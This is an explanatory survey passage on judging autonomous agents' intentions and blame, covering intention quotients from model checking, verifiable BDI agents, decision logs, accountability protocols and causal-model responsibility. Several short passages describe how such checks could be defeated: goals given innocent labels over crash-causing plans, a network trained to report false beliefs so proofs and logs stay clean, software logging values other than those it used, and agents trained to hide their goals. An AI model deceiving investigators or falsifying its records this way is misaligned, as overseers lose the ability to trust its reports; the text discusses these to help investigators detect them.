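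Real agents can have an aim and still fail this test. As *Towards Responsible AI* explains, training may have ended before the agent found the best policy, the agent may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in a simulator whose probabilities differ from those of the real road. The group therefore measures how close the agent came to the best policy. They treat the result only as evidence of intention, since an agent acting at random can happen to behave like one with a plan. The thesis cites Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multi-agent systems, which calls the attempt to define intention formally "the road to hell". Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, also infer intentions from behaviour, but they define intention in causal models.

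### Scope of agency and intention quotient

The test needs three probabilities for each state. P_max is the probability of the event if the agent follows the policy most likely to bring it about from that state on. P_min is the probability under the policy least likely to do so, and P is the probability under the agent's own policy. The group combines them into two measures:

```
scope of agency      σ = P_max − P_min
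intention quotient   ρ = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)
```

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. The safest policy would hit the pedestrian with probability 0.2, the most dangerous policy with probability 0.6, and the car's own policy with probability 0.5. The scope of agency is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The intention quotient is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 0.75, so the car's policy lies three quarters of the way from the safest to the most dangerous.

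A high quotient is weak evidence of intention if the agent had hardly any influence on the outcome. On sheet ice, the safest policy might hit the pedestrian with a probability of 0.50 and the most dangerous with 0.51. A car following the most dangerous policy would have a quotient of 1, even though the safest policy would have lowered the probability by only 0.01.

An accident usually involves a series of decisions. The group calls the sequence of states that led to the harm a trace. They take the plain average of the agency over its states, but weight each quotient by the agency at that state:

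```
σ(trace) = [σ(s1) + … + σ(sn)] / n
ρ(trace) = [σ(s1)·ρ(s1) + … + σ(sn)·ρ(sn)] / [σ(s1) + … + σ(sn)]
```

Suppose that in a trace of two states, the car has a quotient of 1 and an agency of 0.1 in one state, and a quotient of 0.2 and an agency of 0.7 in the other. Weighting the quotients by agency gives an average of (0.1 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.30, compared with a plain average of 0.60. The weighted average is lower because the car behaved fairly safely in the state where its behaviour mattered more.

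### Thresholds and verdicts

To turn the two measures into a verdict, the investigator sets a minimum for agency and upper and lower thresholds for the quotient. The right-hand column gives the values the group used in its experiment.

| Verdict | Condition | Values in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of intentional behaviour | Enough agency and a high quotient | σ ≥ 0.5 and ρ ≥ 0.75 |
| Evidence of non-intentional behaviour | Enough agency and a low quotient | σ ≥ 0.5 and ρ ≤ 0.25 |
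| Not enough evidence | Anything else | σ < 0.5, or ρ between 0.25 and 0.75 |

The trace with two states would get no verdict, because its average agency is 0.4.

The thesis describes the experiment's thresholds as "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that everyone involved agree on them beforehand. It also suggests adapting them to the legal standard of proof, which is beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal trials and the less demanding preponderance of the evidence in many civil cases. But a standard of proof concerns the probability that an accusation is true, while the quotient measures how close a policy is to an extreme. A quotient of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90 per cent probability that the car intended the crash. To work out that probability, a court would need to know how often cars with and without that intention reach a quotient of 0.9.

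The minimum for agency can also prevent a verdict when a car is built to cause harm but is unlikely to succeed. In the introduction's small model of the junction, the crash probability ranges from 1 to 20 per cent among reasonable policies. A car that drives straight out has a quotient of 1, the highest possible, but its agency is only 0.19. With a minimum of 0.5, the investigator could not reach a verdict on that decision even if the manufacturer had built the car to cause crashes. The law does not excuse people because their plans were unlikely to work; for example, a poor marksman who fires at a distant rival acts purposely, however small the chance of a hit.

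### How a model checker finds the extremes

There are too many policies to find P_max and P_min by trying each one. The model in the group's experiment has about 120,000 states and three actions, so the number of possible policies has more than 57,000 digits. Model checkers instead calculate each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

In the junction model, a crash has a value of 1 and a safe crossing a value of 0. For each action available in a state, the model checker averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. It keeps the lowest average when finding the lowest crash probability and the highest when finding the highest. It repeats this for all states until the values settle. This is called value iteration.

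Suppose the car must go once the other car has left, which gives that state a value of 0.01. While the other car is near, going at once has a value of 0.2. Waiting has a value of 0.9 × 0.01 plus 0.1 times the value of the current state, which the model checker has not yet computed. It can start with one estimate that is certainly too low, 0, and one that is certainly too high, 1. The table shows the value of the state in which the other car is near.

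| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.0099 | 0.0119 |
| 4 | 0.00999 | 0.01019 |

The true value, 0.01, always lies between the two columns, so the model checker can stop when the gap is small enough. To find P for the car's own policy, it does the same calculation with only the action that the policy chooses.

Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026), in *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, note that linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find the maximum in polynomial time, which means the computation grows manageably with the size of the model. Value iteration can take far longer in the worst case but is often faster in practice. They also note that at least one policy that always takes the same action in a given state reaches the maximum, so an opponent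 in court could not object that a policy with memory or random choices would have been more dangerous.

Model checkers are complicated and may contain errors. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) extended the model checker Storm to produce, with each result, a certificate that a much simpler program can check. To show that no policy at the junction crashes more than 20 per cent of the time, the certificate would list a value of 0.2 for the state where the other car is near and 0.01 for the state where it has left. The checker confirms that no action in a state gives a higher average than the value listed for that state. For the first state, going gives 0.2 and waiting gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029, so the bound holds. Lower bounds need additional information. The researchers used a proof assistant to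 prove their checker correct, and the certificates helped them find bugs in their own additions to Storm.

With such certificates, the defendant's experts could confirm the extremes without trusting the investigator's software.

### Which policies to compare

The extremes also depend on which policies the investigator allows. In the pedestrian crossing example, P_min was 0.2. If the investigator also allows a car that never moves, P_min falls to 0. The car's behaviour has not changed, but its agency rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and its quotient from 0.75 to 0.83. With the experiment's thresholds, the verdict changes from "not enough evidence" to "intentional". Even the safest possible moving car, at 0.2, would now have a quotient of 0.33 instead of 0, which is too high for a verdict of "non-intentional".

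The group therefore restricts the comparison to reasonable policies. In its experiment, it excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. It suggests that in other applications, investigators might admit only policies that are fair or make progress towards a destination.

The thesis adds that the agent under investigation must belong to the allowed set. Otherwise, its quotient could fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if the investigator excluded all malicious policies, a malicious car could be more dangerous than the supposed maximum. The set therefore has to include dangerous policies and leave out absurdly cautious ones, but the method has no rule for deciding which policies are absurdly cautious. Because that decision can determine the outcome of a case, a manufacturer and a victim would have good reason to dispute it.

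### Scenarios close to the accident

If the original trace gives no verdict, the group adds counterfactual scenarios in batches and recalculates the averages over all the traces. It stops when it reaches a verdict or a set limit on the number of scenarios. There are three ways to generate the scenarios. The first is to turn experts' questions about the accident into traces in the model.

The second uses the variables that make up each state. In the thesis's version, the investigator keeps the movements of the car and the pedestrian the same and varies features of the surroundings that stayed fixed during the accident, such as how slippery the road was. The investigator chooses a range for each feature, and the computer draws scenarios from those ranges. (The 2023 paper calls the variables that change "integral", while the thesis calls them "peripheral".) This still takes some knowledge of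 traffic, but the investigator no longer has to write every scenario by hand.

The third way accepts any trace whose states all lie within a set distance of the original ones. If there is no natural measure of distance, the computer can derive one from the model by treating two states as close if the same actions have similar consequences in both. Such distances take a lot of computation, and it is hard to explain to a user why two states count as close, which would probably make a court uneasy.

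Both automatic methods accept only scenarios that are possible in the model and end in the harmful event. They can accept a scenario even if the car would not have followed the whole trace by itself. At each state in the trace, the model checker calculates how likely the car's policy is to cause the harm from there on. However, the methods do not give a car credit for preventing dangerous situations from arising.

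### The pedestrian study

The group tested the method on a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and part of the road is slippery. The car moves along a 60-metre street at up to 5 metres per second and can accelerate, brake or coast. Chance affects how much its speed changes, and braking may have no effect on the slippery stretch. The pedestrian moves at most one metre at a time and is more likely to use the crossing and avoid the car than not. The full model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions.

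The group did the calculations with TEMPEST, which extends Storm. *TEMPEST* (2021) presents the tool mainly as a way to build "shields", programs that monitor a system as it runs and restrict or override its actions.

The car had a quotient of 0.73 on the original trace, but an agency of only 0.18. Its behaviour was close to the most dangerous possible, but even a careful driver would have had little chance of avoiding the pedestrian on that road. The group therefore generated scenarios in batches of five, varying where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of the car, and whether the truck was there. The table gives averages over five runs.

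| Traces, including the original | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

With 21 traces, the car reached both thresholds, which counted as evidence of intentional behaviour. The quotient had been high enough since the first batch, and the remaining batches raised the agency. Agency is highest when the road is less slippery and the truck is gone, so the verdict depends heavily on what the car would have done in better conditions than those in the accident. That is sensible for judging what the car was aiming for, but it does not show that the car could have avoided this collision.

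The group then compared three cars in the same situation. The 2023 paper gives only the results, but the thesis describes how the researchers had programmed the cars.

| Car | Traces | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
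| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Not intentional |

(The first car is the one from the previous table. Its figures differ slightly, presumably because the computer draws the scenarios at random.)

The three cars are almost impossible to tell apart on the original trace, but one scenario with high agency is enough to distinguish them. The verdict on the second car was still undecided when the group reached its limit of 100 traces. This car had the highest agency of the three, so a lack of influence doesn't explain the result. Its quotient had settled in the middle, so more scenarios of the same kind would probably not have helped.

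The results match what the researchers programmed, but the researchers wrote both the cars and the accident by hand to illustrate the method. The thesis calls the study a "simple toy example". It proposes a proper validation that would ask people to judge the intentions of different agents and compare their judgments with the quotients. This would test only whether the measure agrees with people's impressions, which may be wrong.

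The study also shows how much the result depends on the definition of the event. Both texts count a collision whenever the car and the pedestrian are within five metres of each other along the street *or* across it. Taken literally, this would include a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in the car's lane. The researchers presumably meant "and", but a model checker given the formula as printed would calculate the car's intention to bring about something quite different from a crash.

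### Avoidance, recklessness and commitment

The thesis keeps the two measures but describes events with logical formulas over labelled properties of states, so an investigator could ask about "collision and high speed" as easily as about "collision". It also applies the measures to any set of states, including a "ball", which contains all the states within a chosen distance of the event. Before any accident happens, engineers could use a ball to examine how a car behaves near walls without modelling a whole town.

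An investigator may also want to know whether a car was trying to avoid the event. The probability of avoiding it is 1 minus the probability of reaching it, so the best policy for avoiding it is the worst for reaching it. From this, the thesis proves that the scope of agency is the same for both and that the quotient for avoidance is 1 − ρ. In the pedestrian crossing example, the probability of avoiding the pedestrian ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 and is 0.5 under the car's own policy. The scope of agency is again 0.4, and the quotient is (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 0.25.

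This makes a verdict of non-intentional behaviour harder to reach than its name suggests. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, a car gets that verdict for hitting the pedestrian exactly when it would get a verdict of intentional behaviour for avoiding them. A car that never considered the pedestrian is therefore unlikely to be judged non-intentional. The second car in the study has a quotient of 0.53 for hitting and 0.47 for avoiding, so there is not enough evidence that it intended either.

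The thesis interprets such middling quotients as a sign of recklessness or negligence. An intentionally harmful driver changes its behaviour when the pedestrian becomes vulnerable, while a reckless or negligent one pays them no attention. The second car fits the latter description, but a badly trained malicious car might also have a quotient of 0.53. The thesis acknowledges that an agent that intends an event may still fall short of the best policy because of incomplete training or competing goals. The quotient also cannot distinguish recklessness from negligence, because it does not measure whether the agent was aware of the risk. Even a high quotient cannot distinguish an aim from a side effect.

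Many theories of intention, including Cohen and Levesque's, require commitment, which an average over a trace does not capture. The thesis therefore also defines commitment. An agent is committed to an event if, from some point in the trace onwards, its quotient stays above a threshold as long as the event is still possible but not yet nearly certain. The agent can still give up on a hopeless aim or turn to something else once it has succeeded.

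As written, though, the definition is too broad, because it counts every car that crashes as committed to crashing. It allows the commitment to begin at the last state of a trace. If the trace ends in a crash, the agent no longer has to meet the threshold at that state, because the crash has already happened. An investigator would have to add a rule about how early the commitment must begin.

### What the method requires

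The method needs a correct model of everything relevant to the accident, which often does not exist. The group hopes that realistic driving simulators and digital twins (detailed computer models of particular machines or places) will make such models easier to build. Larger models also take longer to check. Statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from many simulated runs, would need less computation but be less precise.

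The investigator also needs the agent's policy in a form that the model checker can use. If the agent is a neural network, someone has to translate its behaviour into a policy for at least the relevant states. If the policy has memory, the computation increases in proportion to the amount of memory. If the agent makes random choices with unknown probabilities, the investigator has to observe the same decision many times to estimate them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from recordings of its behaviour, might help where the policy is inaccessible, but according to the thesis, its results could be misleading if the agent was trained to hide its goals.

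The model has only one agent that makes choices, and it represents everyone else's behaviour as probabilities. The group argues that this does no harm when the question concerns a single agent and the probabilities are accurate. But the method cannot detect an intention that several agents share, and it does not address cases where a group should answer for an outcome that none of its members intended. TEMPEST can now handle more than one decision-maker. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds reliable methods for games with several players, along with a Python interface. These methods calculate risk by assuming that the other players do their worst. That assumption is useful for guaranteeing safety, but it would be an unfair standard for judging a driver, because pedestrians rarely try to get hit.

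Finally, the method has no access to the agent's beliefs. The thesis gives the example of a car whose faulty vision system reads a speed limit of 30 km/h as 80. The car accelerates to 80 in slow zones, and the method would find evidence that it intends to speed, although it is trying to drive exactly at the limit. The thesis argues that the finding is still useful because, for other people on the road, the fault is systematic and has the same effect as intentional speeding. That may be enough to make the manufacturer repair the car, but a court that wants to know whether anyone meant to break the law would also need an investigator to find out what number the car believed was on the sign.

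## Building agents whose beliefs and intentions can be read and verified

If the car that misread the speed limit had kept its beliefs in a list, an investigator could have looked up the entry for the current limit and found 80. Researchers who work on BDI agents want engineers to design software this way from the start. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) point out that an autonomous system may have to meet reporting obligations after an accident or near miss. They want such reports to explain the system's choices by the information it had and the goals it was pursuing.

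### How a BDI agent decides

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model in the early 1990s, drawing on Bratman's theory of plans. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term objectives. Intentions are the goals it is pursuing, usually stored with the plan it has chosen for each. All of these are data that a programmer can print out.

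The program below controls a robot that frees people from rubble after an earthquake. It is a simplified version of one that Dennis and colleagues wrote in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents.

```
1  new belief "human at (X,Y)"
      → adopt the goal "free the human"
2  goal "free the human"; not at (X,Y); not clear
      → move to (X,Y); add the belief "at (X,Y)"
3  goal "free the human"; at (X,Y); not clear
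      → lift rubble
4  goal "free the human"; at (X,Y); clear; not holding the human
      → lift the human
5  goal "free the human"; holding the human
      → add the belief "the human is free"
```

Each rule begins with a trigger, which is a new belief in rule 1 and a goal in the others. The conditions after the trigger concern the robot's beliefs, so "not clear" means the robot has no belief that the rubble is clear.

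In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues describe the cycle that a Gwendolen agent repeats. The agent selects one of its intentions, finds the rules that apply to it, chooses one (normally the first in the program), carries out the next step and then updates its beliefs from its sensors. Suppose a second robot reports a human at square (2,1). Rule 1 gives the lifting robot its goal. Only rule 2 now applies, so the robot drives to the square. Following rule 3, it lifts rubble until its sensors show that the area is clear. Following rule 4, it lifts the human, and following rule 5, it records that the human is free. It then drops the goal because it believes the goal has been achieved.

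Dennis and colleagues count a goal as an intention once the agent has selected a plan for it. An investigator can therefore find out what the agent intended at any moment by looking at its memory, without comparing its behaviour with the best and worst possible policies.

### Proofs about what an agent believes

Most model checkers examine a simplified description of a program. Dennis and colleagues use AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which runs the agent's own code through all its possible executions. This takes much longer, but nobody can object that the description differed from the software in the vehicle. The properties that AJPF checks combine words about time, such as "always" and "eventually", with operators such as B for "believes" and I for "intends". The group verified this property of the lifting robot:

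```
B human at (X,Y)  →  eventually ( I free the human  or  B the human is free )
```

They could not prove that the robot will eventually believe the human is free, because its sensors may never report that the rubble is clear.

The robot's choices depend on information from its sensors and from other robots. The group therefore lists the beliefs that can come from these sources and has AJPF try every combination, including unlikely ones that a tester might overlook. In the program above, for instance, no rule applies if the robot believes the rubble is clear before it has reached the human, so the robot would keep its goal and do nothing.

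Because the model checker supplies the beliefs, the proofs cover only what the agent chooses given those beliefs, which can be false. Under Rule 2, the robot adds the belief that it has arrived because it has ordered the move, and no sensor confirms it. If its wheels are stuck, it will start lifting whatever is beside it, and every property that AJPF proved will still hold. Similarly, a proof could show that the car that read 30 as 80 never intends to exceed the limit it believes is in force. That proof, together with a log of the belief, would be good evidence that nobody built the car to speed. Investigators would then examine the vision system and ask whether the manufacturer knew or should have known that it misread signs.

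Dennis and colleagues prove a property of the agent's beliefs rather than proving that nothing bad ever happens. Their formula requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. Their explanation in words is weaker, requiring only that the agent never believes something bad is happening. The two differ when the agent has no belief either way. For example, a car that formed no beliefs about pedestrians would satisfy the weaker version even if it ran them over. A proof of the weaker version would therefore help rebut an accusation that the car knew about the harm, but not an accusation that it negligently failed to notice it.

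Conclusions about the real world need further assumptions. AJPF proved that a search robot on a grid of nine squares will eventually believe it has visited every square if it never believes it sees a human. If its sensors and motors also work correctly and the human stays in one place, the robot will actually find the human. Without the last assumption, this conclusion doesn't follow, because the two could keep missing each other. Because the group states its assumptions openly, the other side in a lawsuit could see exactly which ones to attack.

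### Joining a convoy

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to vehicle platoons, in which a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends the leader a request, and the leader instructs the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap of about 17 metres. Once the leader approves the request, the driver of the joining vehicle changes lane and the automatic speed control takes over. Automatic steering starts when the vehicle ahead is less than 20 metres away.

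It would be dangerous to change lane before the gap exists. The group therefore verified the following property, in which G stands for "has the goal" and D for "does":

```
always ( G join  and  not B agreement )  →  always not D change lane
```

A vehicle that wants to join but never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane. The group also proved that the vehicle never switches on automatic speed control unless it believes it has changed lane, and never switches on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. These properties require only caution, so an agent that never did anything would satisfy them all. The group therefore added progress properties, such as that a vehicle with the leader's agreement eventually starts to change lane.

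AJPF took about 12 hours to check some of these properties. It was too slow to check a whole platoon and could not check timing properties. For both tasks, the group wrote a simpler model of a leader and three other vehicles by hand. Uppaal, a model checker for timed systems, checked this model in under three seconds. The group proved that the two sets of results can be combined, as long as the models represent the vehicles and their communications correctly.

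The verified program lacks two procedures, one for keeping the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay and one for dissolving it when the delay persists. When the group added them, AJPF could no longer verify any property. After a crash, an investigator would probably ask about these procedures early.

Dividing the work this way makes later changes take less work. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a component that manages lane changes. It first claims a space in the next lane, much as a driver signals, and takes the space only if that is safe. The agent program needed only minor changes, so the researchers did not have to repeat the earlier proofs about its decisions.

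Dennis and colleagues' three results for a satellite show how quickly the work of verification grows with the number of possible inputs. The satellite has to take up a position in a formation, and each of its three thrusters has a spare fuel line. All three results assume that the satellite receives a manoeuvre plan when it requests one.

| Failures considered | What the agent eventually believes | States | Time |
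|---|---|---|---|
| None | It is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One thruster, always repairable | It is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| Any of the three thrusters | It is holding its position or a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 79 minutes |

The group wanted to extend the second result to all three thrusters, but the check became too large to finish in a reasonable time. Model checking still revealed cases that engineers had missed when they tested the program in simulation and on physical test equipment. In one, a report of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had already abandoned the manoeuvre. In another, a thruster that the satellite had repaired was reported as broken again. The engineers added rules for both cases.

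Model checking also requires someone to decide which properties to prove, whereas an investigator using soid can question a program without defining correct driving. Traffic law is an obvious source of properties, and *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes an attempt to write the British Highway Code's rules on junctions in a restricted form of English that both people and programs can read. Some rules, such as the duty to stop behind the line at a stop sign, translate fairly directly. The vehicle stops, then queries the rules for permission to enter. Other rules use terms that human drivers can interpret but software cannot.

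### Asking the program why

Koeman and colleagues built a prototype that answers questions about a BDI agent after it has run. During the run, the system records changes to the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions, along with the rules the agent selected and the actions it took. The agent's state at any step can be reconstructed from this record, so the system doesn't need to store a full copy each time. A user can ask why the agent performed an action, held a belief or had a goal, and the system works backwards through the record to find the answer.

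If an investigator asks why the rescue robot lifted rubble, the system answers that the robot had selected a rule containing that action because it had the goal of freeing the human and believed it was at the right square. The system stops there unless she asks for more, which keeps explanations short. If she then asks why the robot believed it was at that square, she learns that the belief came from another rule and not from a sensor, which would lead her to the weakness in rule 2.

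The system translates the program's symbols into ordinary language using a dictionary that the developers write for each application. The group tried this on a program that guides a drone between the legs of an oil rig, choosing a route based on the wind and the acceptable risk. The program's developers thought the explanations would be useful to expert drone operators, but the group had not yet done a formal evaluation.

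The prototype cannot explain why an agent did *not* do something. This may be the most important question after a crash, when people will want to know why the car did not brake. A record of what happened also does not show what the agent would have done in other circumstances. To find that out, an investigator could use soid's approach or run the agent again with different beliefs.

The labels in a BDI program have no meaning to the computer. A car manufacturer could name a goal "reach the destination" and attach plans to it that cause collisions. The system would then report, correctly, that the car pulled out because it had that goal. To find the deception, an investigator would have to examine what the plans do, and so would again be inferring purpose from behaviour.

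### A duty to answer

A system that can answer questions is not yet accountable to anyone. Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, define answerability as an obligation that one agent owes to a particular person or to another agent. Simplified, it reads:

```
if    the account-taker asks question q,  and  q is within the agreed scope
then  the agent must send a valid reply within the agreed time
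```

The two sides also agree on a language for the questions and on how far back the questions may go. A reply is valid if it follows from the agent's record and includes reasons, some of which must be essential, meaning that the rest of the record would not support the answer without them. If the record supports no answer, the agent may say so.

An agent can always satisfy the definition by sending its entire record as its "reasons", because this leaves out nothing that could support the answer. The account-taker would then be in much the same position as the French claimants with their COBOL code. Cranefield and Oren remark in their 2026 survey that a human is most unlikely to be able to analyse a full record. They suggest that the agent offer a summary, which the two sides can refine through further questions. The agreed time limit also matters, because if a company needs to answer only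 for the past hour, "no answer" is a valid reply to any question about the hour before.

The record has to include options the agent rejected and plans that failed, but it need not include everything. Cranefield and colleagues propose looking for the smallest record that supports the same answers as the full one to every question within the scope, but they leave open how to find it.

### Recording decisions faithfully

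All of this depends on an accurate record. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state, so that investigators could find out how and why an accident happened.

A recorder stores whatever the software sends it, which may differ from what the software used. A car's software could base a decision on one estimate of the other car's speed and log another, by mistake or by design. Secure logging doesn't prevent this, because it only protects a record from later changes. Piskac's proposal would use formal reasoning to guarantee that the records match the states behind the decisions.

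The guarantee for a BDI agent is that whenever it acts, the log contains the beliefs and the goal that led it to select the plan. This is easy to state and may also be fairly easy to provide. Koeman and colleagues put the logging commands into the software that runs Gwendolen programs, so an agent's programmer cannot forget them. A proof that this software logs correctly would cover every agent that runs on it. With ordinary software, someone would first have to decide which of perhaps thousands of variables count as beliefs. Piskac accordingly treats how such states arise in modern software as an open research question.

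### Agents that hold one another to account

When several agents work together, they also need to establish who owes an account to whom. *Computational Accountability*, by Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, gives the example of two painters, Ted and Bill. Ted underbids Bill for the job of repainting Jim's white room white. Out of spite, Bill paints the walls black during the night. Ted now needs twice as much paint and cannot do the job at the agreed price, so he breaks his commitment through no fault of his own. Bill caused the problem, but a system that tracks only formal commitments would blame Ted and overlook Bill, because Bill had made no commitment to anyone.

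According to Cranefield and Oren, Baldoni's group later proposed that an agent should be accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted. Before accepting a goal, the agent may state the conditions it needs to achieve that goal. If it asks for too little, it is accountable for the failure. This settles disputes quickly, but it is hard on Ted, who would be accountable because he had not made white walls a condition. In an earlier paper, the group had asked how he could possibly have foreseen the change.

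The group built its ideas into JaCaMo, a framework for programming multi-agent systems. It combines a language for BDI agents with tools for programming their shared environment and the organisation in which they hold roles (*RV4JaCa*, 2022). In Baldoni's version, an agreement records who must give an account to whom, about which task and under what conditions. An account is a sequence of events, and an agent can assemble its account from the accounts of the agents that worked on parts of the task. In *Exceptions and Accountability for Robust Applications of JaCaMo*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues use these chains of accounts to make systems more robust. If a blocked road stops a delivery, for example, the problem is reported to an agent that can respond. Accountability here helps the system recover without anyone having to decide who was culpable.

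Baldoni's agents follow procedures that a designer set in advance. Cranefield and Oren want agents from different organisations, with different goals and knowledge, to be able to question one another and argue about the answers. They describe a fictional earthquake in which a robot delivers supplies hours late, and wounded people get much worse. When the human operator asks for an explanation, the robot replies that it took a detour to make way for a rescue and met an obstacle that was not on its map. The operator then asks why it had not requested a new map. The robot cites a rule that allows such requests only if the current map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old.

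The operator lowers the limit to one hour and tells the mapping drones to fly more often, postponing their maintenance. A few days later, several drones break down. The operator's supervisor demands an account from the operator, who had not asked a technician about the effects of less maintenance. Cranefield and Oren expect the main benefit to be that each inquiry improves the rules, as this story illustrates. But a remedy can also cause the next failure, and they list the choice of remedies among the unsolved problems. Nobody has yet built agents that can do all this, so Cranefield and Oren propose simulated tests and competitions to encourage the work.

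### When the agent has learned its behaviour

Most agents in use today learned their behaviour from data, so they have no list of beliefs to read. Agents built on language models do write out plans, but nothing guarantees that they follow them.

BDI researchers reply that only part of a system needs explicit beliefs. In both the platoon and the satellite, conventional control software handles continuous tasks such as steering. A middle layer turns streams of measurements into simple beliefs, such as "the thruster is broken", and the BDI agent makes the few decisions people will want reasons for. Learned components could do the work of the lower layers. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) also gives the high-level decisions to a BDI agent so that engineers can verify them. It adds that translating the verified properties into ordinary language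 would let people without formal training check that the properties match what the system is supposed to do.

This approach works well when the important choices are few and depend on facts that are easy to name, as when a vehicle joins a platoon. At the junction, the agent would need beliefs such as "the other car is turning" and "the way is clear", and a neural network would probably supply them. Suppose the maker of the pathological car had trained this network to report a clear way whenever a collision would look like the other driver's fault. The BDI agent would then form innocent beliefs and intentions. Every proof about its decisions would be correct and its log would be accurate, but the car as a whole would still seek crashes. To discover this, an investigator would have to test the network itself or compare the whole car's behaviour with what a safer car would have done.

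Engineers also have to choose this design before any harm occurs. A regulator could require it for new vehicles, but an investigator has no beliefs to look up in a car that a single neural network steers directly from camera images.

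## Defining intention and blame in causal models

Researchers who use causal models define an agent's intention by its reasons for acting, which are what it believed its action would cause and how much it valued the results. A program may have had such reasons even if it stores no intentions. The researchers represent the beliefs with variables, equations and probabilities, and the values with utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for the agent. From these they calculate responsibility, blame and intention. Ward and colleagues remark that BDI frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion instead of defining it.

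### Causes and degrees of responsibility

In a causal model, each variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables. A very small model of the junction crash needs only one interesting equation:

```
crash = 1 if the car goes and the other car drives straight on, otherwise 0
```

To find out what would have happened otherwise, an investigator makes an intervention, which means she replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and solves the other equations again. If she sets "the car goes" to 0, the crash no longer happens, so going was a cause of it. Lawyers call this the but-for test.

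The but-for test fails when an outcome has more support than it needs. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) gives the example of a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. No single vote made a difference, so by this test nobody caused the victory. The paper uses a broader definition of actual causation, by Halpern and Judea Pearl, which lets the investigator change some other facts before checking whether the outcome depends on the action. If five of the other voters had chosen the loser, the result would have been 6 to 5, and any remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. Each vote therefore counts as a cause. The definition also requires that the action and the outcome really happened, that the outcome still occurs under the other changes if the agent acts as it did, and that the cause includes nothing unnecessary.

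The number of changes gives the degree of responsibility:

```
responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
```

Here *k* is the smallest number of changes after which the outcome depends on the action. In the 11 to 0 vote, *k* is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6 to 5 vote, *k* is 0 and each of the six majority voters has a responsibility of 1. These six values add up to 6, so they are not shares of a whole.

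Judgments of cause and responsibility depend on what the model includes. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If the model records only who threw, both throws are causes, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Billy's throw is no longer a cause, and the responsibility of Suzy's throw rises to 1. That falls back to 1/2 if the investigator refuses to consider a world in which Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws and misses. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) acknowledges that one event can cause another in one model but not in a closely related one.

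### Blame as expected responsibility

Responsibility depends on the facts, whereas blame also depends on what the agent believed before acting. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the average responsibility over all the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and each thinks it equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

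The degree of blame depends on which beliefs the investigator uses. A doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and a patient dies. The degree of blame is 0 relative to the doctor's actual beliefs, but high relative to the beliefs the doctor would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern expect lawyers to argue about which beliefs are appropriate. In the Model Penal Code's terms, the doctor's actual beliefs bear on knowledge and recklessness, while the beliefs the doctor should have had bear on negligence. Similarly, the car that read a limit of 30 as 80 is blameless for speeding relative to its own beliefs, but not relative to those a working vision system would have given it.

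### Blameworthiness and the cost of doing better

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add both. Their degree of blameworthiness compares an action *a* with an alternative *a*′:

```
δ = P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′),  or 0 if this is negative
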